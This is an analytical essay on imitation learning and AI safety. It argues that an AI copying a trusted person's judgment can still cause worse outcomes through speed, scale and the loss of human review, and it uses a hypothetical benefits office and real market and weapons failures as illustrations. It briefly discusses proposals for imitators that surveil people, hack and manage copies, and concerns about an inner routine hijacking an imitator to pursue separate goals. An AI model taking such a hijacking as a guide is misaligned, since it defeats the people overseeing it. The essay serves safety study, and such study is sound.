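# Imitated Human Judgment at Machine Speed and Scale: Why the Same Outputs Can Have Different Consequences

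## What it means for an AI to match a person's outputs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of what someone else did. Engineers mostly use it for practical tasks, such as making a car steer the way a good driver does. In AI safety, some researchers argue that if developers could train a system to produce just the outputs that a particular, trusted person would produce, it would be as safe as that person, and its developers could skip the much harder job of giving a machine good goals. One objection is that even if the copying succeeds, the same decisions can have different consequences. A person works slowly, colleagues check the work, complaints come back, and whoever holds the post has to answer for it, while a machine with the same judgment may carry out the same decisions immediately and by the thousand.

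An imitator is an AI system trained to produce the outputs a particular person would produce in the same situation. The person rarely has one fixed output for each situation. For example, an editor who cuts the same paragraph on two different mornings may well produce two different versions. So the imitator has to match the person's output distribution, which is the probability of the person producing each possible output, given what they have seen so far.

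In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe a person's behavior as a policy. In slightly simplified notation, the policy is π(a | h), the probability that the person takes action *a* after history *h*, which contains all earlier actions and observations. They define the environment separately as μ(o | h, a), the probability that the next observation is *o* after history *h* and action *a*. The environment is everything that responds to an output, such as colleagues, reviewers and customers in an office, or machines and markets elsewhere. An imitator learns π but does not have to learn μ, because the world itself produces the observations.

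Their toy example shows why probabilities matter. A woman handles client relations at an expensive travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client needs a restaurant for the evening, she sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no answers about what the client wants: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a place that looks good on Instagram. One client might want the star every night and the vegetarian dishes on two nights out of three. She works by intuition and could not write these numbers down. An imitator that always sent the most likely answer would give this client vegetarian restaurants every night. Clients in the example quit once the evidence of a wrong mixture passes 100 to 1, so he would quit after a dozen recommendations.

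The learner that Cohen and colleagues built does better. It starts with about half a million candidate models of the woman, acts only where the leading candidates agree, and otherwise asks her to choose. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked her about 487 times on average, and no client quit. This toy example favors the learner because her true policy is among the candidates from the start, which nobody could promise for a real person. But it shows clearly what success means, which is that the clients' evenings go as they would have if she had made every choice herself.

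### What "indistinguishable" claims

The claim that an imitator is indistinguishable from a person is about frequencies over many cases, and it means little without specifying what the examiner may look at and how closely. Alan Turing's original 1950 test gave an interrogator a few minutes of conversation. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets a much harder test. Its strong form requires every human H to have a machine counterpart m(H) whose "information outputs" no detector, even one that combines people and computers, can statistically distinguish from H's. The comparison covers something like a year of life, including times when H is sleepy, distracted and slightly tipsy. The detector may use up to 10^30 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations (the Effective Altruism Forum version allows 10^35).

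One commenter thought the chance of any AI passing this test was under 1%. The difficulty matters less here than the phrase "information outputs", which covers what H writes, says and orders, but not what other people or machines do with the orders or how many machines are giving orders at once. The post also doesn't specify whether response time is part of the output. If it is, a machine that answers a thousand times faster than H fails immediately; otherwise, passing doesn't show how fast the machine is.

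### Two arguments for trusting the imitator

The post uses its strong test to prove a claim about safety. It first defines a friendly AI modestly, as one that gives the same outcome, or the same distribution over outcomes, as continuing with the present human system of government. The proof begins by replacing the US president with an accurate machine copy and leaving everyone else in place. If the world then went detectably differently, the rest of the world would have acted as a detector and picked out the machine. The machine would have failed the test, which contradicts the assumption that it passes, so the world must go the same way as before. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until no human has any formal or informal control. A second version starts with the best possible team of up to ten billion people, judged by any standard, and replaces its members in the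 same way.

The argument is neat and needs no theory of what goes on inside the machine. The post concedes that a world-sized detector stretches the Turing test, and suggests that a local interface around each person would do nearly as well. Most objections in the comments are about whether anyone could recognize such a machine. One commenter imagines an applicant who passes a trustworthiness test for bank tellers, gets the job, steals everything within reach and flees. The author replies that "indistinguishable" covers all circumstances, including unobserved ones, so a machine never met the criterion if it turned on its owners when H would not have done so. That is reasonable as a definition, though it gives an employer no way to tell which applicants are trustworthy. But anyone who assumes accurate imitation from the outset has already accepted that the machine would act as H would, even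 when unobserved.

Another commenter worries that copies that are perfect individually might behave unexpectedly as a group, just as adding grains of sand to a pile one at a time can end in a small avalanche. The author replies that a thousand piles from the same well-mixed batch will differ slightly, but each will fall within the same distribution. That is right for piles of the same size, and every swap in the proof keeps the size fixed, because one machine replaces one person, receives that person's messages and does that person's share of the work. The author adds that nobody would need to physically remove the people, since one could feed the world's inputs to the machines and have robotic police and soldiers carry out the outputs. That would also leave the number of positions unchanged.

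The other argument is narrower and its conclusion more cautious. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter ask only whether an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person. But training tends to make an advanced imitator hard to tell from a person. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction from this kind of system must therefore explain rigorously how the training would go wrong. Most of the paper rebuts six such explanations, most of which involve some routine inside the imitator taking over its behavior to pursue separate goals.

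Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to choose whatever actions earn the highest score. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict such agents when they plan over the long term, and to regulate imitators less strictly. The leading language models fit neither description cleanly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement-learning agents that a training penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The arguments about imitators apply to them only to the extent that the penalty keeps them close to that model.

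The strength of the indistinguishability argument depends on which of its two premises it relies on. One is that nobody has ever controlled humanity, but every person so far has had one body and a limited number of working hours. Some lacked the wish to control humanity and others lacked the means, and history does not make it easy to tell these cases apart. An accurate imitator inherits the person's restraint, but whether it also inherits the person's lack of means depends on how its operators run it, which the paper does not discuss. The premise about extinction is stronger because unwillingness to see everyone die is part of a person's judgment, which the imitator copies. Most harms, though, are much smaller than extinction and require no ill will, only an ordinary mistake made often.

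### Faster than a person, and very many of them

Operators have a strong reason to run imitators at a volume no person could match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that imitation has a safety advantage, because the system is only trying to produce outputs from safe humans, but identifies a basic problem with it, because nothing suggests that a pure imitator would become more capable than the people it imitates. If each output can be no better than the person's, an operator who wants more from the machine has to have it produce more outputs.

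Michael Cohen had said as much six years before the paper with Hutter. His 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether imitators could bring about global coordination and preventive policing, or even a "singleton" (a single decision-making power over the whole world), and so stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. To collect the data he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they type. The system learns the group's policy, and the developers freeze it once they are satisfied. Cohen lists two reasons for optimism. The imitators could "run much faster than a human thinks", and there could be very many of them. Each running instance is a copy, and in the comments he gives the copies jobs such as monitoring computers and individuals, hacking, writing code, making money and managing other copies. (A commenter on the Turing-test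 post calls it the usual plan to copy a safety researcher and let the copy think at high speed.)

In the discussion under the 2019 post, a commenter points out a problem with Cohen's version in which the system hands a decision back to the real people whenever it expects to learn enough from their answer. If the imitator runs much faster than they do, they cannot have seen everything it has seen. Cohen accepts part of this and withdraws one of the jobs he had proposed for the system, learning new skills from a textbook. He thinks it could still do the other jobs even if the humans had time to review only the last hundred or so actions and observations. That may be true for a quick question about a suspicious video, but it is harder to believe for a manager who has been running a department since the humans last looked.

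The organization-chart proof does not support this proposal, because it compares a world with a person in a certain position to a world with a machine in the same position. No position is held by ten thousand identical people who each think a hundred times faster than their colleagues, so there is no human original whose results the copies could reproduce. Each output may still be exactly what the person would have written, but the effect of producing ten thousand of them in an afternoon depends on the conditions under which equal outputs lead to equal outcomes.

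### Trusted to do what, and where

Philosophers who write on trust mostly describe it as trusting someone to do a particular thing. On that view, being "as trustworthy as the person" is not a single quality that a good enough copy would take over whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* uses Russell Hardin's three-part form, "A trusts B to do X", and notes that we rarely if ever trust people completely. Onora O'Neill makes the same point in a talk to a general audience, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* If a pollster asks whether you trust elementary school teachers, she says, the sensible reply is "To do what?" She might trust a teacher she knows to teach the youngest class to read, but on no account to drive the school minibus. Karen Jones, whose objection appears in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust*, holds that the three-part form misses a more basic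 kind of trust, the kind that terror undermines. The form still fits well when we are handing someone a job. It also fits when we hand the job to a machine, even if one thinks, as many of these philosophers do, that trust proper requires the possibility of betrayal and that something like an alarm clock can disappoint us but not betray us.

The X in Hardin's formula usually includes a setting. A manager who trusts an official with claims trusts her to decide as many as one person can in a day, with a colleague reviewing her decisions and an appeals desk available. The evidence for that trust, years of decent results, all comes from the same arrangement. O'Neill gives the everyday example of the shop where she buys her socks. She trusts it because it takes them back without asking questions, and so has made itself vulnerable to her. She would have less reason to trust a shop that sold the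 same socks but didn't accept returns. An accurate imitator reproduces the official's competence at the task, but not the colleague's review or the appeals desk. Those are missing unless someone provides them again, on a scale that matches the new volume of work.

In a hypothetical case, an officer in a benefits office decides 40 claims a day, and 1% of her draft decisions are wrong. A second reader checks the drafts and catches half of the errors. When the officer regularly misreads some type of claim, the problem is discovered after ten working days. The office then acquires an AI that imitates her and handles 40,000 claims a day. On any given claim, it reaches each possible decision with the same probability as she does. With the same mix of claims, 1% of its drafts are therefore wrong too, and on the same types of claim.

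## When equal outputs guarantee equal outcomes

The AI gives the same output as the officer on every claim, so using it in the same environment guarantees claimants the same results. This can be proved in a few lines.

### The proof

Consider a history of *t* steps, where each step is one action and the observation that follows it. If hₖ stands for everything before step *k*, the probability of the whole history is a product with two terms per step:

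P(history) = π(a₁ | h₁) · μ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The π terms describe what the actor does, and the μ terms describe how the environment responds. Suppose the officer refuses a certain kind of claim with probability 0.2, claimants appeal a refusal with probability 0.1, and she reverses herself on half of the appeals. The probability of a refusal, then an appeal, then a reversal is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. The 0.2 and 0.5 are π terms because they describe her decisions, and the 0.1 is a μ term.

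Suppose an imitator replaces her, and its policy π′ satisfies π′(a | h) = π(a | h) for every action a and history h. If the environment μ stays the same, every term in the product is unchanged, so every history has the same probability as before. An event, such as "the office wrongly refuses a hundred claims in March", is a set of histories, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. So every event, including any disaster, is as likely as before.

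The proof needs very few assumptions. It works even if μ is unknown, random, changing over time and dependent on events from years earlier. The machine's internal workings don't matter. The two policies only have to agree on histories the person could have reached, because in the same environment the imitator never reaches any others. The history as defined here leaves out harms the actor never hears about, but the same proof covers them if each observation also includes a record of the rest of the world, which the policy ignores.

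This central part of the organization-chart argument is sound, and the product makes it easier to see its two premises, that the π terms are equal and that the μ terms are equal. Tests of the imitator's outputs give evidence about whether the first premise is true, but they can't establish the second, because the μ terms depend on where the imitator is used.

### When the copy is only nearly exact

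Nobody can expect a learner to match a person perfectly from the start, and small differences compound because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If an imitator makes some actions 1.01 times as probable as the person does, a history made up of such actions can be 2.7 times as probable after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as probable after 1,000. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the errors over the entire time the imitator operates.

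The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed does this by underestimating. It weights each candidate model of the person by how well that model predicted her real choices. At every step, it assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives. At step 1,000 of one run of the travel-agency example, the leading candidates' estimates of the probability of a particular set of four answers for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the learner used 0.11. After the learner has done this for every action, the probability left over, θ, is the chance that it asks the person instead.

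As long as the true model is among the leaders, the learner's own probability for an action can't exceed the person's. When the times it asks her are included, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times hers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that θ shrinks, in the sense that the sum of θ³ over infinitely many steps has a finite expected value.

Their Theorem 5, which they call "Preserving Unlikeliness", turns this into a claim about bad events. Let *p* be the probability that a bad event happens within *t* steps if the person makes every choice. Let *q* be the probability that it happens with the imitator running and the true model among the leaders throughout. Their proof arrives at this inequality:

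q · exp(−c / q^(1/3)) ≤ p, where c = (t² · s)^(1/3)

Here *s* is a constant that depends on the number of possible actions, the true model's starting weight, and a setting for how cautious the learner is. The published theorem solves the inequality for *q*, with a small loss of precision. If *p* goes to zero, so does *q*. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person acting is therefore also unlikely with the imitator. The true model could also drop out of the leading group, but in the travel-agency example, with equal starting weights, the chance that this ever happens is at most about five in a billion.

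Cohen and colleagues concentrate on rare events for good reason. Earlier results assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be. But people keep devastating events rare in a world they mostly run, so an increase from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%. A companion result, Theorem 4, limits how far the two distributions over whole histories can drift apart. The limit grows with t^(2/3), so the average drift per step goes to zero, although the total may not.

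The theorem's numerical bound is much weaker than its wording suggests. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality constrains *q* only when *p* is below exp(−c). With the travel agency's settings and equal starting weights, *c* is about 6 × 10¹⁹, so *p* would need some 27 billion billion zeros after the decimal point. No client quit in the 20 runs, which is good experimental evidence for the learner but doesn't follow from the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the starting weight is a weakness. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the paper, a commenter asks whether he can keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of (1 + ε) of the person's. Cohen thinks so but has not proved it. He gives a 75% chance that the bound is loose because of his method of proof and not because of the algorithm.

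*c* also grows with the number of steps, in proportion to t^(2/3). The AI in the benefits office decides a thousand times as many claims per day as the officer, which makes *c* a hundred times as large. If the inequality had begun to limit events at a probability of one in a million, it would now begin only at one in 10⁶⁰⁰. An older result by Ross and Bagnell, which Cohen and colleagues cite, has a similar form. For tasks that restart after T steps, an error rate of ε per action in situations the person encounters can grow to as much as T²ε when the imitator acts alone.

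Commenters on Cohen's post disagree about what this means for iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train a series of models, each to imitate a team that uses copies of the previous model. One worries that the models could drift further from the person with each round. Another replies that the scheme only makes the imitation last longer, so the developers need a more cautious setting, with a limited downside. Cohen thinks the bounds for each round would chain together, but "they would definitely grow".

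The analysis so far concerns copying errors. If the imitation is exact, θ is zero, *q* equals *p*, and the guarantee holds for any number of steps. Outcomes can then differ only if the conditions for the comparison are not met.

### The fairness condition

Cohen and colleagues label every action to record whether the imitator or the person chose it. In Section 9 of their paper, they use "fair" as a technical term unrelated to justice. An environment is fair if the probabilities of the next observation don't depend on any of these labels, past or present. In a fair environment, the same action after the same history has the same effects, whoever chose it.

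The definition also covers the person, whose policy is fair if she doesn't act differently because the machine made some of the earlier choices. An officer who reads a file less carefully because "the system" opened it would violate this half of the condition.

Theorems 4 and 5 require a fair environment, but the earlier theorems don't. In an unfair environment, the learner still comes to choose as the person would and asks her less and less often, but events may not turn out as they would have if she had been choosing. Cohen and colleagues write that if the environment treats identical actions differently depending on who selected them, "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes".

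In the benefits office, the officer and the imitator each decide 40 claims a day, so they don't differ in speed or volume. The second reader still catches half of the officer's wrong drafts, but the office sends the imitator's drafts straight to the claimants because the manager has seen the test results and knows that the imitator is as good as the officer.

| | Officer, with a second reader | Imitator, with no reader |
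|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decision goes out, per claim | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least one goes out in a day (40 claims) | 18% | 33% |
| None goes out in a five-day week (200 claims) | 37% | 13% |

One can describe this as two environments, or as a single environment that includes the reader only when a draft is labeled "person". Under the second description, the environment is plainly unfair. Nothing in the drafts reveals the difference, and an examiner who compared them for a year would find no reason to prefer either source.

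The product formula also gives the size of the difference. If the policies are equal and the environments are μ and μ′, the π terms cancel, and for any history that is possible with the officer,

P′(history) / P(history) = the product, over all steps, of μ′(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ) / μ(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

Each wrong draft that goes out contributes a factor of 1/0.5, or 2. A history in which the office drafts ten wrong decisions and sends out all ten is therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely without the reader. The average number of wrong decisions sent out doubles, but long runs of uncorrected mistakes become far more common. These runs matter most where harm builds up, for example if a family can cope with one missed payment but not four.

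Given the formula, the remark about what imitation accomplishes seems a little too strong. An accurate imitator in an unfair environment still produces drafts of known quality, and anyone who also knows how the new environment treats those drafts can work out the results, as in the table. The officer's record can't replace that calculation, because it reflects both π and the old μ.

Besides a second reader, the environment includes people who may respond differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine made the decision. Claimants might appeal more or less often if they believe a computer wrote the letter. Someone who has found wording that gets a false claim past the officer may hesitate to try it on her again, but not on a machine. Once people respond differently, the imitator can encounter histories that the officer would never have reached, and matching her outputs perfectly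 on everything she has seen no longer guarantees equal outcomes.

Some differences can affect outcomes without changing the outputs. Commenters on Cohen's post point out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that computing an answer has side effects that the theorem leaves out. They have in mind hostile software that might exploit the hardware it runs on, but the point also applies to differences that involve no hostility. An officer who decides claims also sits in an office, overhears things, and notices that a colleague looks worried. The formal model includes her decisions, but it would include those other effects only if someone added them as actions.

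### More steps than any career holds

The proof compares *t* steps by the imitator with *t* steps by the person, which is easy to forget when *t* is very large. At 40 claims a day and 220 working days a year, the officer would decide 352,000 claims in a 40-year career. The AI passes that number on its ninth working day. In a year it decides 8.8 million claims, which would take her a thousand years.

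Suppose one claim in a million leads her to a disastrous mistake, such as approving a fraud so large that the office runs out of money. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 30% over her whole career and more than 99.9% over the AI's first year. The guarantee still holds, because the chance would be just as high if she decided 8.8 million claims under the same conditions. But someone who hears that the AI is "as safe as she is" will probably think of a year of her work or her whole career, and the statement is false for those periods.

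If the extra claims would have needed decisions anyway, and the alternative is a thousand officers of the same quality working under the same conditions, the officers would make just as many disastrous mistakes on average as the machine. It is then unfair to blame the machine for doing a thousand people's work. This argument doesn't cover new volume, as when an office starts to reopen old claims because doing so now takes little work. It also compares the machine with an organization instead of one trusted person, and nobody tested the machine against an organization.

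The larger difficulty is that it is unknown what the person would do after so many steps. The policy π(a | h) must be defined for histories of several million claims, but no human being has ever had such a history, so her record can't show how she would decide. She might have become wiser, or bored, or stopped caring. A developer who wants the machine to keep deciding as she did in her tenth year is choosing an idealized version of her. The post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* favors imitation but accepts part of this difficulty. Its author calls it nontrivial for the model to keep acting like you in new circumstances and "when it runs for a long time". It may also be unclear what acting like you would mean after a few centuries of work.

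Cohen and Hutter, in their argument about extinction, describe indistinguishability from humans as a target that is "fundamentally existentially safe". If the work lasts no longer than a human could actually sustain, and humans have worked in that setting, we can at least check such a claim against their record. Beyond that, the claim rests on our general idea of what people are like. That idea may well be enough to support a claim about extinction, since it is hard to imagine the officer coming to favor extinction after more than a hundred years of work, but it is much weaker support for a claim about her error rate.

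### Response time as part of the output

In these formulas, *t* counts steps, not elapsed time. The environment receives an action, returns an observation and waits for the next action, whether that takes a second or a month. This is the usual setup in machine learning, and it works well for board games.

For agents in faster-moving settings, *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) criticizes the assumption that the environment can pause while the policy picks an action. In the model used by *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the world advances one frame at fixed intervals. At each frame, it applies the action the agent has submitted by then or, if there is none, a default action, which is usually to do nothing. The agent is then a procedure that runs in time, rather than a function that turns a situation into probabilities for actions.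 Two procedures that would eventually give the same answer can have different effects because one gives it later.

One can add time back to the step-by-step model. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ramstedt and Pal do this by adding the agent's latest action to the environment's state. That action takes effect while the agent is choosing the next one. They prove that a policy acting turn by turn in this enlarged environment collects rewards in the same way as it would acting in real time in the original. For the benefits office, a simple version would make each step last one minute and add an action called "no decision yet". The officer, who takes 12 minutes per claim, would choose that action in about 11 of every 12 steps of an eight-hour day.

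An imitator that matched this policy exactly would also do nothing for 11 minutes out of 12, so it would be as slow as she is. The proof would cover it completely, including its delays. The AI the office bought issues about 83 decisions a minute over the same eight hours. By this standard it is a very bad imitation, and an examiner timing its decisions could detect the difference almost at once.

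The strong Turing test leaves open whether response time counts as an output, but either way, an operator who changes the speed can't assume that both the π terms and the μ terms stay the same. If response time counts, the π terms differ. If it doesn't, the π terms can be equal, but the μ terms then have to include the effects of timing, because what happens after a decision often depends on when the decision arrives. Speed can help people as well as harm them. A refusal letter that goes out at nine in the morning may reach someone who can still phone before the rent is due, while the same letter a week later may not.

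The exception is an environment that waits for the model. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that training in environments that stand still while the model reasons works well for coding and most computer use, because little changes there until the model acts. If an imitator writes a program in four minutes that would have taken a person two days, and nobody runs it until a reviewer has read it properly, the difference in speed may have no effect on what the program does. Similarly, a claimant's file changes little while it sits in a drawer. But the officer's colleagues, the bank that makes the payments and the people who open the letters keep working at their own pace, even when decisions come a thousand times faster, at more than one a second.

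## Speed and the time left to intervene

The harm that a fault does depends on how many decisions go out before someone stops it:

harmful decisions before the stop = throughput × detection lag × share of decisions that are wrong and take effect

Throughput is the number of decisions that all copies together carry out per unit of time. Detection lag is the time from the first harmful decision until someone notices the fault and stops it.

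Suppose that all the benefits officer's wrong drafts come from one type of claim that she misreads, and that the office has somehow found enough second readers to keep up with the imitator and catch half of its wrong drafts, as they do hers. In both cases the office discovers the fault after ten working days. By then the officer has sent out 40 × 10 × 0.005 = 2 wrong decisions, and the imitator has sent out 40,000 × 10 × 0.005 = 2,000.

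Each claimant faces the same 0.5% risk during those ten days, but the imitator does worse over an equal number of claims. The officer learns of her mistake after 400 claims and can get the next 399,600 right, whereas the imitator has already decided 400,000 by then. In the product formula, a complaint is an observation that reaches the officer at about step 400 and the imitator at about step 400,000, so the μ terms differ even though the office and the claimants are the same. Someone would have to stop the imitator after 4.8 minutes of office time, instead of 80 hours, to keep it from doing more damage than the officer.

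### Why the lag doesn't shrink with speed

A faster system shortens part of the lag because it produces evidence of its faults sooner. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong decision complains, a complaint takes five working days to arrive, and the office sees a pattern only at the second complaint. The officer makes a mistake every five days on average, so the second complaint arrives about ten days after the first mistake. The imitator makes its second mistake about two and a half minutes after its first, so the office discovers the fault after about five days. By then the imitator has made about 1,000 wrong decisions, instead of the 2,000 it would have made in ten days.

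Faster decisions won't shorten the remaining five days, because the post still has to deliver the letter, the claimant has to open it and perhaps ask a friend whether it can be right, and an official has to read the reply. Other signs of a mistake can take much longer to appear. An annual audit comes no sooner when the office decides more claims, and a family may be months behind with the rent before anyone outside the household notices.

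Even when instruments detect a problem at once, people need time to understand it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. The control room had some 2,000 alarms. A repair tag hid the indicator for the first valve, and the indicator for the second had failed. Scharre doesn't blame the operators, who acted on the best information they had.

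### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two failures in American financial markets show what happens when a fault runs at machine speed. Neither system imitated a person, so the failures are evidence about speed and how long a fault goes undetected, but not about how well a system that imitates people would make decisions.

In July 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital was installing new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the stock-market regulator's order in the case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003, and in 2005 had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete. The new code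 reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

The old function started running on August 1, when 212 customer orders set it off, and it kept sending smaller orders for them after they were complete. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

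A clerk could also lose count of which orders were complete, but speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", as the SEC puts it. A clerk making one trade every ten seconds would make 270 in 45 minutes. At Knight's average loss of $115 per trade, the clerk would lose about $31,000, and probably less, because so few trades would hardly move prices. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded, its trades made up more than half of the volume, and prices moved by over 10%.

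Knight had evidence of the fault before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit didn't trigger an automatic stop, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

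The staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

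### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Knight's software was faulty, but a program can also do damage at high speed while following its instructions. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, two American market regulators, traces that day's crash to a large trader's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program sold at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least that size, the same trader had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

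By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the report, as reprinted in Mother Jones (2010). Over the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, passed contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised volume without adding lasting buyers, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster when volume rises. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilized when trading resumed.

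*The Flash Crash*, a study of audit records for E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders behaved the same way on May 6, the day of the crash, as on May 3–5, holding small positions and trading large volumes. It concluded that they did not cause the crash. The same behavior was harmless on three days and part of a crash on the fourth, as we would expect if the π terms stayed the same and the μ terms changed. The comparison between the five-hour sale and the 20-minute sale is less clear, because markets were already under stress on May 6 and the five-hour sale also took account of prices. We can't tell from it how much of the crash came from speed alone.

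### Higher prices without a mistake

Speed can change results even when no decision is wrong and the formula for harmful decisions therefore gives zero. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large online retailers in the United States, collected over about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones about 30% more.

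Brown and MacKay show how the fast retailers' speed can raise everyone's prices without any collusion, even though these retailers look like tough competitors. Here is an example with invented numbers. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) thousand packs. Each seller's most profitable price is then $3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4.

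Now suppose one seller can reprice at any time, while the other must keep its price for a week. The slow seller knows that the fast one will follow it part of the way up or down, so it gains fewer customers than before by cutting its price and loses fewer by raising it. Its best price is now about $4.29, and the fast seller responds with $4.07. Both sellers earn more, and their customers pay more. The fast seller still uses the same pricing rule, and only the timing has changed.

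Brown and MacKay fitted a more detailed model to the five retailers. In their simulation, average prices were 5% higher than if all five had set prices at the same time. That estimate depends on the model, and the price gaps between retailers could have other causes, such as customers who will pay more at a shop they already use. But there is direct evidence that the fast retailers react to the slow ones. In the three days after one weekly retailer changed a price, the two fast retailers changed their prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual. Sellers can also pay for faster repricing. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown note that one service offered hourly repricing for $79 a month and reactions within 90 seconds for $249.

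When two pricing rules react to each other, the effects can compound. Brown and MacKay mention a bookseller on Amazon that set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, until the book cost nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, that would take about 52 rounds. If both sellers repriced weekly, the increase would take a year, and someone who checked after a month would find the book at about $259. If they repriced every 90 seconds, it would take 78 minutes.

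### Four weapons with the same judgment

Scharre's analysis of weapons comes closest to the comparison between an officer and her imitator, because he holds the judgment fixed and changes how the military uses it. He defines damage potential as the damage a failed system could do before a human operator could correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system works, how long correction takes and, for a weapon, its ammunition and range.

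He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. Suppose the algorithm starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones:

| Weapon | Time it can operate | Damage before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that operators fire at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, after which operators can stop firing |
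| Harpy, a munition that searches a wide area for radars | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target each, but operators may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| Drone that asks a person to approve each target (hypothetical) | Long patrols over a wide area | One missile astray, after which the operator can refuse further strikes |
| Drone that attacks without approval (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

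Two of these weapons are imaginary, and Scharre offers no data on how often any of them would fail. The comparison still shows that the same mistake can affect a single target or use up a whole load of missiles. A drone eventually runs out of missiles, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the fault, but an office that sends letters has no such limit.

Scharre also describes a man who may have prevented a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he correctly reported a malfunction. An accurate imitator of Petrov would have reached the same verdict, and could have done so in a fraction of a second. So an imitator can be fast without losing the person's good judgment. But when that person is wrong, a fast imitator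 leaves other people less time to object.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of policy recommendations for the US Congress, calls for giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds may be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, but it is very little time to question a plausible one. The proposal exempts time-critical defenses. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre explains that some defensive systems already intercept incoming rockets and missiles on their own, under human supervision, because waiting for approval could take too long.

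### Delay, repair and reversibility

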